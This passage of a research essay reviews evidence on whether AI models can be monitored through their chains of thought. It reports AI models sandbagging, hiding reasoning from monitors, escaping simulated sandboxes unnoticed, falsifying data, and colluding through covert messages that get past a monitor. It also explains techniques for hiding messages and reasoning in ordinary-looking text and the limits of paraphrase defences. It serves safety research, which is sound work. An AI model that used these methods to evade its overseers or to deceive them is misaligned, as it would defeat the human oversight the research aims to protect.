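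The monitor that also read the actions was the first layer of the production system, which is not specifically designed to find sandbagging. It almost never flagged the wrong answers from either model, even when the models did not try to hide what they were doing. On the programming tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging when Astra was not told to evade the monitor, and 2.1% when it was. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

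These figures are for individual answers, but a developer can look at a whole test. A fall from 84.8% to 68.9% on 400 questions means about 64 extra wrong answers. A monitor that caught 10% of them would raise about six correct flags, which might be enough to start an investigation. But if it also flagged 2% of the other 336 answers, it would raise about seven false alarms, and the correct flags would be easy to dismiss.

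The decoy-server test suggests that Astra may conceal things without being told to. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. In other runs, Astra received a message that a monitor was reading its reasoning but could not see its actions. Astra then wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained no written reasoning. OpenAI says it did not see this reaction to monitoring in Sol.

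OpenAI attributes this to Astra's awareness of monitoring, but the message also specified what the monitor couldn't see, and Astra had already been instructed to attack. In the sandbagging test, telling Astra only that its reasoning was monitored left detection about as high as before. The evidence is therefore stronger that Astra exploited a monitoring gap it knew about than that it generally hides from monitors.

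OpenAI also asked the models to make themselves easier or harder to monitor in the impossible coding tasks. When asked, Astra made its hacks harder to detect, but not easier, while Sol hardly changed. A misaligned model with this ability might be open during a test of monitorability and less open afterwards, so a good score would be weaker evidence that the model can be monitored.

### Whether Astra's better behaviour makes up for this

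OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it considers the model better aligned than Sol. It had both models continue 54,218 internal coding tasks, and its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

A less monitorable model could also get fewer flags because the monitor misses more. If the monitor hypothetically caught 80% of Sol's serious cases and 40% of Astra's, the true numbers of serious cases would be about 91 and 85, and most of the difference would disappear. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because serious cases include actions such as deleting stored data without permission, which a monitor can see whatever the reasoning contains.

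Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured misbehaviour without relying on a monitor and found a larger improvement. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo therefore doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment.

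### Better prediction means less need to write

The November 2026 OpenAI study that tied controllability to reinforcement learning and model-generated data also found that models can do more without written reasoning (no-CoT capability) if their base model has lower perplexity or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. OpenAI calls controllability and no-CoT capability imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes from the two together that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

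Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_T, its perplexity is

(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(−1/T)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to 1/4 lowers the perplexity to 4, which is better. Some tokens are hard to predict without calculation, such as the answer in a text that states a problem and then its solution without showing the working. A model that learns to predict such tokens has presumably learned to do more of the calculation in a single pass through its layers.

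draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence for the same connection and asks all leading laboratories to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what they can do without writing. The connection is awkward for developers. They could stop grading reasoning at little cost, but better prediction is one of the main things they are trying to achieve.

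Results reported in March showed that controllability declined with more post-training, but OpenAI's own investigation of Astra found that it rose over the course of reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models. Both findings can be true, because the effect may depend on what the training involves. Some of the decline reported in March may also have been due to length, since reinforcement learning often makes chains of thought longer, and longer ones are harder to control. Whatever the explanation, developers can no longer count on more reinforcement learning to keep controllability low.

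OpenAI has also found that controllability and no-CoT capability have risen together over several generations of models. This makes sense, since a model that doesn't need its chain of thought for the task can write whatever the instruction asks for in it. But successive models differ in many ways, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

### AISI's trends

AISI has tested models from more than one company. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change, and warned that the foundations of that oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. In the December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from pre-release tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening,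 some faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

In one set of tests, models had to answer competition maths problems without any written reasoning. AISI measures a problem's difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. A model's time horizon is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. In the December results, Astra's horizon was about 40 minutes, while no previously tested model had exceeded about 6. In AISI's assessment for the system card, the horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol.

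AISI warned in September that contamination might have inflated Astra's result. If the training data included the problems or close variants, Astra could have remembered answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for the tests. But OpenAI independently found that Astra could do many more tasks without reasoning, including some that required an immediate number. The increase is therefore probably real, although it may be smaller than eight- or ninefold.

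AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions to do so.

In a third experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions.

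The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 that AISI tested with the safeguards switched off. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs (45% of the remaining 36%). If the model tended to refuse when an escape would have been conspicuous, the remaining attempts were also easier to hide. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to rely on monitoring actions instead of reading the reasoning. OpenAI found Astra's actions somewhat more revealing than Sol's, but AISI's results suggest that this is not a general pattern. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

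AISI's work on Astra in September raised two more practical problems. The model reasons in a compressed style that is generally understandable but contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear. Users also see only summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing in AISI's long simulations of cyberattacks, so an outside evaluator who relied on them would have had little to read. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors and makes no claim about how monitorable the model is overall.

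### The dispute over recurrent depth

Around the time of Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used a technique called recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth sends each token through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. For example, if a model has 100 layers and runs the middle 50 three times, each token passes through 200 layers. The model can therefore do a longer calculation that nobody can read.

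The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He assumed from the report that Astra's recurrence was limited and that the model still depended on its chain of thought. He was more worried that companies would keep increasing the number of repetitions until models did most of their reasoning in their activations. Greenblatt had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and he said the investigation had relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought.

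Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards unmonitorable models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the two sides had jointly written the July 2025 paper in which they warned of a loss of monitorability and asked developers to report how monitorable their models were.

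Pachocki's figure reassured several critics. Repeating layers a few times is similar to building a model with more layers, which developers have always done. It also differs from a recurrent network, because the unreadable computation doesn't keep growing as the text gets longer. But nobody outside the company can check the figure, and a factor of two in depth could still noticeably affect what a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

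OpenAI's denials also leave open whether recurrent depth contributed to Astra's *no-CoT capability*. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture do not account for the increase in *controllability*, but its November study found that some architectural changes do increase no-CoT capability. draganover mentions Astra's reported design as an example of a change that could add to the effect of better prediction.

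OpenAI denies putting significant direct pressure on the reasoning, but rewards for the output could still have affected it. Pachocki gives a reason to suspect something like this. He writes that modern models mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other models, and that developers have to supervise many of these interactions. This blurs the boundary between what developers grade and what they leave alone. He also attributes the decline in monitorability to models becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without it.

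Another possible cause is the training data. The internet now contains a lot of discussion about how companies read chains of thought, and a model that learned this in training might write more guardedly. OpenAI could test this by training a model without such text, but I know of no result that settles the question.

Some critics think the decline is too large for a general gain in capability to explain, because Astra's time horizon without reasoning is far above the trend of earlier models. However, contamination may have inflated that time horizon. The critics also note that the drop is largest in tests where open reasoning would count against the model, such as those on destructive actions. This fits a model that has learned to keep such reasoning out of its chain of thought, though in several of those tests the gap mostly disappears when the chains of thought are long enough.

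The cause matters because it determines what developers can do. If a training method made Astra's reasoning more controllable, OpenAI may be able to change that method for its next model, and it says it is investigating this. If better prediction is mainly responsible, the next base model will probably be harder still to monitor, even if OpenAI makes no mistakes. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) accepts that OpenAI's ability to rely on chains of thought is diminishing and calls for widely mandated safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond some limit, which the system card does not specify, unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

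## Can a model hide a computation in ordinary-looking text?

When Astra wrote about sunlight on a desk instead of the trivia question, the text contributed nothing to its answer. Encoded reasoning would threaten monitoring much more. In that case, the description of the desk would contain the steps of a calculation, in a form that Astra could use later but a monitor could not read. Models have rarely managed this in tests, though some have become good at hiding a message, which is one part of it.

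### Messages and calculations

Suppose a model has to add 4, 8 and 5, keeping only the remainder after dividing each running total by 3. The remainders are 1, 0 and 2. If the model receives these remainders, it only has to hide them as a message in a paragraph about gardening. If it receives only 4, 8 and 5, it has to calculate the first remainder and hide it, recover it a sentence later, add 8, and hide the new remainder, all while writing sensibly about gardening.

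A model can do a sum this short without writing out the steps, so hiding them in its text would help only with longer calculations. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* estimates that hidden reasoning could allow up to as many steps as the number of layers times the number of tokens. A model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in one pass, but if it could hide a result in each of 1,000 ordinary-looking tokens and build on it in the next, it could do about 100,000.

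In that 2023 paper, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research demonstrated a very short hidden computation. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to give political answers that matched the user's views, which it had to infer from a biography in two steps. Its answers matched those views 54% of the time when it answered directly, and 80% of the time when the researchers taught it a code in which harmless wording recorded the result of the first step. A model that chose among the same wordings at random did no better than one that answered directly, so the improvement came from the information in the wording, not from the extra words. But the researchers had supplied the code, it held only one intermediate result, and the model failed to learn it properly in two of six training runs.

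### When training forbids particular words

A model might also develop a code by itself if training penalises the words it would normally reason with. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* tested this on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The reward was a score for the right answer minus a penalty for forbidden words in the chain of thought.

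- In multiplication problems, the penalty first applied to the multiplication sign, and the model wrote "times" instead. Each time the researchers extended the list, the model found another notation, even after they had banned about 70 alternatives.
- In a task about a coin that is repeatedly turned over or left alone, the penalty applied to "heads" and "tails". The model replaced them with two unrelated letters.
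- In questions about what characters in a story believed, the penalty applied to the characters' names, and the model found other ways to refer to them.

The researchers used the coin task to test whether the model relied on the replacements. They started the model's reasoning with one of its two letters, using the same letter in every problem. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. A fixed letter should be correct in about half the problems, so this is roughly the accuracy one would expect if the model relied completely on the letter. Starting the reasoning with the same words but no letter did not affect accuracy.

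In the story task, the model's habit of replacing names spread to names it had never seen in training. This happened almost as soon as the penalties began, and the model's answers stayed about as good as before, though it still used some real names. The researchers worry that penalising something trivial, such as swearing, could teach a model to conceal serious matters too, but they only tested whether the habit spread from some names to others.

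Replacing known words is much easier than concealing a plan. The monitor in these experiments was a list of forbidden strings, and a human reader would easily recognise a multiplication written with a different sign. If a model planned to disable a company's security software and called the software "the garden", its text would still describe finding out who watches the garden, waiting until they leave and hiding the evidence. To hide the plan, the model would have to disguise how the steps relate to one another as well as what they are about, and still be able to follow them itself.

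To make the code easier to find, the researchers also let the model learn the coin task before introducing penalties, and penalised very short responses so that it couldn't simply stop reasoning. Even so, only one of three final runs on the coin task succeeded within six hours.

### Asking models to disguise their reasoning

In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked two Gemini models to answer hard science questions while making their reasoning look like it was about another subject, such as chemistry instead of physics. According to METR, neither model could evade the monitors without losing a lot of accuracy. METR repeated the test that August with two Claude models and GPT-4o. It kept only 152 questions on which written reasoning had helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet considerably, because a model that can answer without written reasoning can write anything in its place.

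The monitors could usually tell disguised answers from ordinary ones. Given a random answer of each kind, OpenAI's o3 would rate the disguised one as more suspicious about 94% of the time. Even GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, would do so 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The monitors also made mistakes because the subjects overlap. One flagged ordinary reasoning about a biology experiment as hidden chemistry because the reasoning named two chemicals used in the procedure.

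When METR turned on the models' reasoning mode, the monitors caught nearly every attempt, because the models first wrote out their plan for the disguise in their reasoning. Developers can no longer rely on models revealing such plans, because Astra can leave so much out of its reasoning when told to.

Emmons and colleagues also planted wrong answers in their questions as hints. A simple hint states the answer, while a complex one requires the model to calculate it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated this test on eleven models from six families in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026). All eleven followed simple hints to some extent, often without mentioning them. With complex hints, most models chose the planted answer without mentioning the hint barely more often than chance would predict. The largest excess over chance was 17 percentage points, in Qwen3.5-122B,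 and no other model exceeded about 5.

Whether a hint is complex depends on the model. When the hint required multiplying long numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy in working it out by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A developer who argues that a model cannot do dangerous reasoning without writing it out therefore has to show this for each model separately.

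Dhoot and colleagues found that models usually mentioned the hints even when they could have worked them out silently. This helps monitoring, but the habit could disappear if training penalised it. When a model ignored a complex hint, the experiment can't show whether it couldn't work the hint out or was less willing to use it once it had to reason openly.

### Comparing hidden reasoning with filler

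A model can answer a secret problem correctly without hiding any reasoning in its text. It may have solved the problem silently, or benefited from the extra computation that comes with writing any tokens. In *NEST*, Artem Karpov controlled for both. He tested five models on arithmetic, equations and mazes, using problems that each model could solve with ordinary written reasoning but not by answering at once. The model had to solve each problem secretly in a text that answered an unrelated question. To control for the extra computation, it also tried each problem after writing 400 full stops.

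Karpov counted a success only if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it wrote the full stops. No combination of model and task had a success rate above 11%, and most had a rate of zero. The table covers the problems on which only one of the two methods worked.

| Model | Worked only with hidden reasoning | Worked only with full stops |
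|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because hidden reasoning had to be correct and unnoticed, while the full stops only had to lead to a correct answer. Some models also refused the task or reasoned openly, so the figures partly measure willingness to do the task as asked. Still, if the hidden steps had helped much, the first column would contain more than a handful of problems.

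The study tested 34 models on an easier task, in which they only had to hide a sequence of numbers they were given. Many failed almost completely, but Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits without a mistake, and the monitor didn't notice messages of this kind. Accuracy rose from one version of Claude Opus to the next, although no model could hide 16 or more digits without errors.

### Training models to do it

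Prompting may fail to bring out an ability that a model could acquire through training. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Julian Schulz, Lukas Fülle and Rieke Fruengel, September 2026) uses both prompting and training to compare three skills: hiding a message, reasoning in openly illegible text, and encoded reasoning. The models had to show these skills in their answers rather than their chains of thought, so that poor control over the chain of thought would not affect the results.

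One study prompted eight leading models, and several could hide a message well. When the models had to encode their reasoning, they got the first few hidden values right but did no better than chance on the rest. The researchers think the models had calculated those first values silently and then hidden them as a message.

Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave a similar result. The model learned to produce illegible reasoning almost immediately and to hide messages within about 100 training steps. Encoded reasoning was tested on problems with five hidden values, each with two possibilities. After 760 steps of training on this task, the model got only 69% of the values right and was close to chance from the third value on. A model that knew the first two values and guessed the rest would average 70%.

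Training on worked examples was more effective. Models needed between 300 and 2,100 steps to learn to hide a message. Encoded reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn, and in several combinations of model and task, the model never learned it. The researchers suspect that encoded reasoning requires too much of a single pass through the network, which has to recover the last value, calculate the next one, hide it and continue the visible text. They did not test this explanation.

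The one exception was a puzzle about packing items of different weights, where models learned encoded reasoning under all three methods. An answer to this puzzle tries several packings, and it hardly matters which, so the model can use those choices to encode its reasoning without making the text look odd. With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 got the right result from a hidden 24-step calculation 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. None of the other eight models could do this.

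To check that the models were using the hidden values, the researchers changed one value partway through. A model that was calculating silently and only recording its results should have carried on correctly. None did beyond the first three or four values. Most continued from the false value, and the others lost track. The researchers call this good but inconclusive evidence, because the altered text was unlike anything the models would normally have written.

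The most worrying result was that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a much larger model, learned to use the code in the packing task even though the reward depended only on the final answer, as it does in much ordinary training. However, the researchers had described the code to it, so it did not have to invent one.

The study suggests that encoded reasoning is less likely to arise by accident than earlier experiments with hidden messages and substituted words implied. But the researchers did not run reinforcement learning on any frontier models, and the more capable models did better at the packing task. Coding agents also make many arbitrary choices, which the researchers advise monitors to watch especially closely.

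### Astra's secret maths problems

In a more realistic test, OpenAI had Astra secretly solve an unrelated maths problem while working on a software project, and hide the answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so that it would need written reasoning. Astra could solve them during the project, but a monitor that read its reasoning and actions always detected this. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some problems during the project that it could solve when they were its only task.

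OpenAI concludes that Astra is not capable of encoded reasoning, and that it probably can't carry out complex misaligned reasoning without alerting the company's monitors. The first conclusion is reasonable for a model that has only been asked to hide its reasoning, though training might give it that ability. The test doesn't establish the second conclusion, because the monitor was told to look for irrelevant maths, which stands out in a software project. A monitor in ordinary use has to recognise misbehaviour that nobody has described to it.

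The test also leaves out problems that Astra can solve with little or no written reasoning, and such problems will become more common as base models improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports, citing the system card, that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It could do this without having learned to encode its reasoning, just by leaving things out of its chain of thought.

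### Rewording as a test and a defence

Researchers can test for encoded reasoning by paraphrasing a model's reasoning, having the model finish its task from the paraphrase, and checking whether its accuracy falls. Rewording should destroy any steps hidden in the choice of words. A clumsy paraphrase can also damage ordinary reasoning, so researchers need to paraphrase some of that for comparison. If accuracy falls by 2 points for ordinary reasoning and by 30 for the suspect text, clumsy paraphrasing leaves about 28 points unexplained.

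Rewording can also serve as a defence while the model is still reasoning, and Roger and Greenblatt measured how much hidden information would get through. They built their own codes, which they expected to be stronger than anything current models would invent, and hid random messages in models' answers. GPT-3.5-Turbo reworded the answers, and a decoder then tried to recover the messages. If a message of n bits comes through intact in a fraction f of cases and is otherwise completely scrambled, each answer carries about

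n·f − H(f) bits, where H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

For example, a 30-bit message that survives 5% of the time carries about 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 bits.

The best form of the defence left at most about 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text (roughly 170 English words). Recording one remainder from the gardening example takes 1.6 bits, so a model could pass on fewer than two remainders per kilobyte. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* concludes that this would make encoded reasoning mostly useless.

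The defence depends on a paraphraser that can't use the secret code itself, which in practice means a weaker model. Such a model may not understand difficult reasoning well enough to reword it safely, especially in computer programs, which a small change can break. It also can't replace details that have to stay exact. In the 2023 experiments, rewording barely harmed solutions to maths problems but noticeably reduced the quality of answers to open-ended requests. It would also have made GPT-4's responses take about 50% longer.

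*Conceptual Steganography* (2026) reported that hidden information can survive standard paraphrasing in the reasoning of four leading open-weight models. A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing is still a warning sign, but the lack of a drop is now weaker evidence that the text hides nothing.

### Whether dangerous plans would be visible

Even if models can't encode their reasoning, we can count on a monitor to spot a dangerous plan only if the plan is too complicated to work out silently, the steps the model has to write down look suspicious, and the monitor recognises them.

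Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers intends to steal a model's weights. It needs to know how large the files are, which machines can reach the internet and when the backups run. A conscientious administrator would write down the same facts, so the agent can record them in plain language without encoding anything. It only has to leave out what it intends to do with the information, and it may need very little reasoning to decide that.

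A plan can therefore require a lot of written reasoning without being visible in it. If the plan takes 40 steps and 35 of them also serve the agent's ordinary work, the agent has to do only five without writing them down. If those five are spread out among the notes, it may never have to do more than one or two in a row. The plan would then not meet Bürger and colleagues' condition for monitoring to work, which is that the suspicious content itself must require enough consecutive steps.

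The objection applies to some plans more than others. Working out how to defeat an unfamiliar security system could take a lot of reasoning that wouldn't fit into the agent's ordinary work. The agent also has to act eventually, and a monitor may notice it copying the files even if its notes looked harmless.

Astra's maths problems could not test the objection, because an agent working on a software project has no reason to make notes about unrelated maths. A harder test would use secret tasks that depend on the same notes as the visible task, and measure how often a monitor notices when the agent starts using those notes for the secret task.

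## Covert messages between models

Models can hide a short message much more easily than a calculation, but a hidden message is useful only if someone else can read it. In 1983, Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described hidden communication as a problem about two prisoners.

The prisoners are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages through his agents, provided that he can read everything and it looks harmless. He allows this because he hopes to trick one of them with a forged message. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they insist on authenticating their messages by attaching something that only the real sender could have produced.

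The authentication can itself carry a secret message. Suppose it consists of r bits, so that a random forgery passes once in 2^r attempts. According to Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners can use c of these bits to communicate secretly without affecting the visible message, which leaves r − c bits to protect against forgery. With 20 bits, a forgery passes about once in a million attempts, but if the prisoners use 8 of them for secret messages, it passes once in 4,096. Under reasonable conditions, discovering that the channel exists can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the authentication.

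### What a covert channel needs

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) deals with the same problem in language models. A covert channel between two of them depends on several things:

- a sender with a reason to pass something on in secret;
- a receiver that sees the text;
- a convention that both follow, so that the receiver interprets the text as the sender intended;
- enough capacity for the message;
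- a warden who misses it.

A model can hide a message in choices that a reader would not question, such as which of several equally natural sentences to write. A choice among k equally natural options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a choice among four sentences can carry 2 bits. Ten such choices can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million prearranged messages. In practice, some options are more natural than others, which reduces this capacity. If writers use one of two wordings 90% of the time, a sender that matches this frequency can convey only about 0.47 bits per choice on average, instead of 1.

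The amount of information a message can hide is seldom the main obstacle to covert communication, because a single bit can be enough to signal whether the receiver should go ahead with something it can already do. A reason to communicate covertly and a shared convention for interpreting the messages are harder to establish, and both depend on which models are communicating.

### Agents, monitors and copies

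Agents that work together already send each other messages, so a covert message would have a recipient. They may also have an incentive to share secrets if developers reward them for a joint result. But two agents that haven't interacted before need a shared convention for hiding messages, and they can't negotiate one openly while a monitor is reading. They can also usually see each other's messages but not each other's chains of thought.

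A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought could also be the receiver of a covert message. The agent could use the message to tell the monitor to ignore something, but it is less clear why the monitor would comply unless the agent's misbehaviour served the monitor's own goals. A monitor that is a copy of the agent may not need a message. *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026) trained one model to misbehave as an agent and to approve the same misbehaviour as a monitor, which it could do without any signal from the agent.

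Copies of one model may already share a convention, because they have the same weights and so tend to make the same associations. Two people who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main station. Copies of a model should be even better at guessing each other's choices.

Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, tested covert communication between copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked copies acting as sender and receiver to separately match four secret values to four sentences about the weather, and both favoured the same matching. When the sender used this matching, a receiver with no experience of the sender identified every value. When the researchers gave the sender a conflicting matching, the receiver at first got every value wrong, but by the eighth round it had learned the new matching from being told whether its guesses were right.

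Shared expectations helped less with other subjects. For example, separate copies agreed completely on how to match the values to compass directions, but receivers still made many mistakes at the start of the game. Copies therefore do not always use a convention that they can describe when asked.

A shared origin doesn't give copies of a model a reason to communicate. They may have different instructions and tasks, and a developer can reward one copy for catching another. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as a reward for joint success or a habit of cooperation that training has reinforced. It could also come from a misaligned goal that all the copies share, but then showing collusion would require evidence of that goal.

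### When a penalty favours hidden collusion

*Hidden in Plain Text*, a 2024 paper by Yohan Mathew and colleagues, gives early evidence that penalising visible collusion can favour hidden collusion. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* cites it as showing that models can develop hidden messages during reinforcement learning against a monitor. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) reports that the collusion Mathew and colleagues found arose from misspecified rewards and could survive paraphrasing.

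If two agents lose reward only when an overseer notices them sharing forbidden information, they have the same incentive to hide what they are doing as the penalised agent in OpenAI's 2025 experiment. Hiding it is harder for two agents, however, because a sender gains nothing from a new way of hiding information until the receiver can interpret it. Both have to change in compatible ways, which is presumably easier if they learn together.

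Mathew and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged in some experiments. Dineen and colleagues report that in these, separate models studied labelled examples and rewrote the agents' instructions. This left open whether two agents with fixed weights and instructions could establish a hidden channel by themselves.

### A convention learned from feedback

Dineen and colleagues found that models could send each other covert messages. In their simplest experiment, a sender saw one of four secret values and was told to keep it confidential. It then chose one of four accurate summaries of the same public report, and a receiver guessed the value from the summary. Afterwards, both learned only whether the guess was right. They had no codebook, no private way to agree on one, and no memory of earlier games.

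In principle, this feedback is enough for the receiver to learn which value each summary stands for. If the sender always chooses the same summary for the same value, each wrong guess rules out one value for that summary, so only one remains after at most three mistakes. But the sender has to be consistent, and neither agent knows at the start what the other will do.

Each of nine pairings of models played 15 games of 24 rounds. Six pairings ended up above the 25% expected from guessing, and two copies of Sol reached 95%. When the researchers continued Sol's games from the eighth round with and without further feedback, the pairs with feedback finished about 29 percentage points higher. Sol also learned to read messages from Claude Sonnet 5, but Sonnet read Sol's no better than chance. Models therefore don't need a shared origin to communicate covertly, and a model that can send such messages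 can't necessarily read them.

A second experiment was more realistic. A security company's agent wrote updates based on a public report about an incident, and a customer's agent had to decide which of four connections to block. Only the security company's agent had information identifying the malicious connection, and it was instructed to keep this confidential. But the two agents scored as a team whenever the customer's agent blocked the right connection. A monitor compared each update with the public report and was instructed to block any update that disclosed which connection was malicious, including through a coded message.

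The table shows each sender's average results over ten 60-round games. Sol was always the receiver and the monitor, and a blocked message counted as a failure.

| Sender | Correct decisions at the end | Final messages that passed the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

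Luna and Sonnet failed for different reasons. The monitor accepted most of Luna's messages, but the receiver could not work out the finding from them. The monitor stopped nearly all of Sonnet's messages. Opus succeeded in three of its ten games.

Several checks confirm that Sol's messages carried the finding. When the researchers gave the receiver an update that Sol had written for a different finding, the receiver followed that update in all 160 decisions. Without its memory of earlier rounds, the receiver was right only 26.2% of the time on the original messages. With memory of only the latest eight rounds, its accuracy returned to 95.6%.

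The monitor was the same model as the sender and receiver, so a lack of ability does not explain its failure. It read each message without the history from which the receiver had learned what the sender's wording meant. Testing a monitor with that history is an obvious next step that Dineen and colleagues did not take, though the monitor might also need to know the secrets to recognise the pattern.

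Paraphrasing the final messages reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 45%. If wrong guesses are spread evenly, this is a drop from about 1.9 bits per message to 0.14, out of a possible 2. But in three new games where a paraphraser rewrote every message from the start, the agents still learned to communicate, reaching final accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. Some paraphrases also changed facts in the updates, which would be a serious drawback in real work.

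In the simpler experiment, messages could contain the secret before the receiver had learned to read it. The researchers used the final messages and the true values to build a key to what each summary had come to mean. The key decoded fourth-round messages more accurately than the receiver had at the time.

To separate what a sender reveals from what the receiver understands, they define the accuracy of an ideal receiver that knows the sender's habits. If there are K equally likely secrets and q(m | s) is the probability of message m when the secret is s, that accuracy is

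V = (1/K) · Σ_m max_s q(m | s)

The formula takes the best guess for each message and adds up how often those guesses would be right. Suppose there are two equally likely secrets, and the sender writes message A 90% of the time for the first secret and 30% of the time for the second, and message B otherwise. Then V = ½ · (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.8. A receiver that hasn't learned anything would be right only half the time, so testing that receiver would miss the leak.

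These experiments give strong evidence that agents can pass secrets covertly, but weaker evidence about whether they would do so in ordinary use. There were only four possible secrets, and the agents got immediate feedback over many similar rounds. The scoring also rewarded them for communicating the secret, which directly conflicted with the sender's instructions. Real systems can contain similar conflicts, such as when two companies' agents work toward the same goal but must keep their companies' data confidential. The risk is greatest when the same agents work together repeatedly and can tell whether each exchange helped.

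### Measuring what a hidden message is worth

The traditional definition of steganography compares a suspicious text with ordinary text, which makes it hard for overseers to apply to a model's reasoning. Nobody has a collection of reasoning known to be ordinary, and building one would require already knowing which examples hide something. Even with such a collection, a perfect code would leave no statistical difference to find.

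Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, instead compare how useful the text is to different readers. One is the receiver, which may know the code. The other, called the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the text. For each reader, the usable information is

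I = best average score with the text − best average score without it

The steganographic gap is I_rec − I_sen, the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's. If the receiver gains anything, dividing by its gain gives a normalised gap:

1 − I_sen / I_rec

Suppose both models pass 40% of some difficult programming tests. After reading a text, the receiver passes 90% and the sentinel 50%. Their gains are 50 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 40 points and the normalised gap is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. This means the sentinel benefits 80% less from the text than the receiver does. If the sentinel also reached 90%, the gap would be zero, even if the text looked strange.

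The measure compares gains because the two models may start from different levels. A weaker sentinel that improved from 10% to 70% would gain 60 points, more than the receiver, even though its final score was lower, and the gap would be −10 points.

The measure is close to its maximum in the experiment with the security updates. Guessing gives 25%. With the same messages, Sol reached 98.8% with its history and 26.2% without it, which are gains of 73.8 and 1.2 points over guessing. The normalised gap is therefore 1 − 1.2/73.8, or about 0.98. The copy without the history is a good sentinel here because it has the same abilities and lacks only the learned convention.

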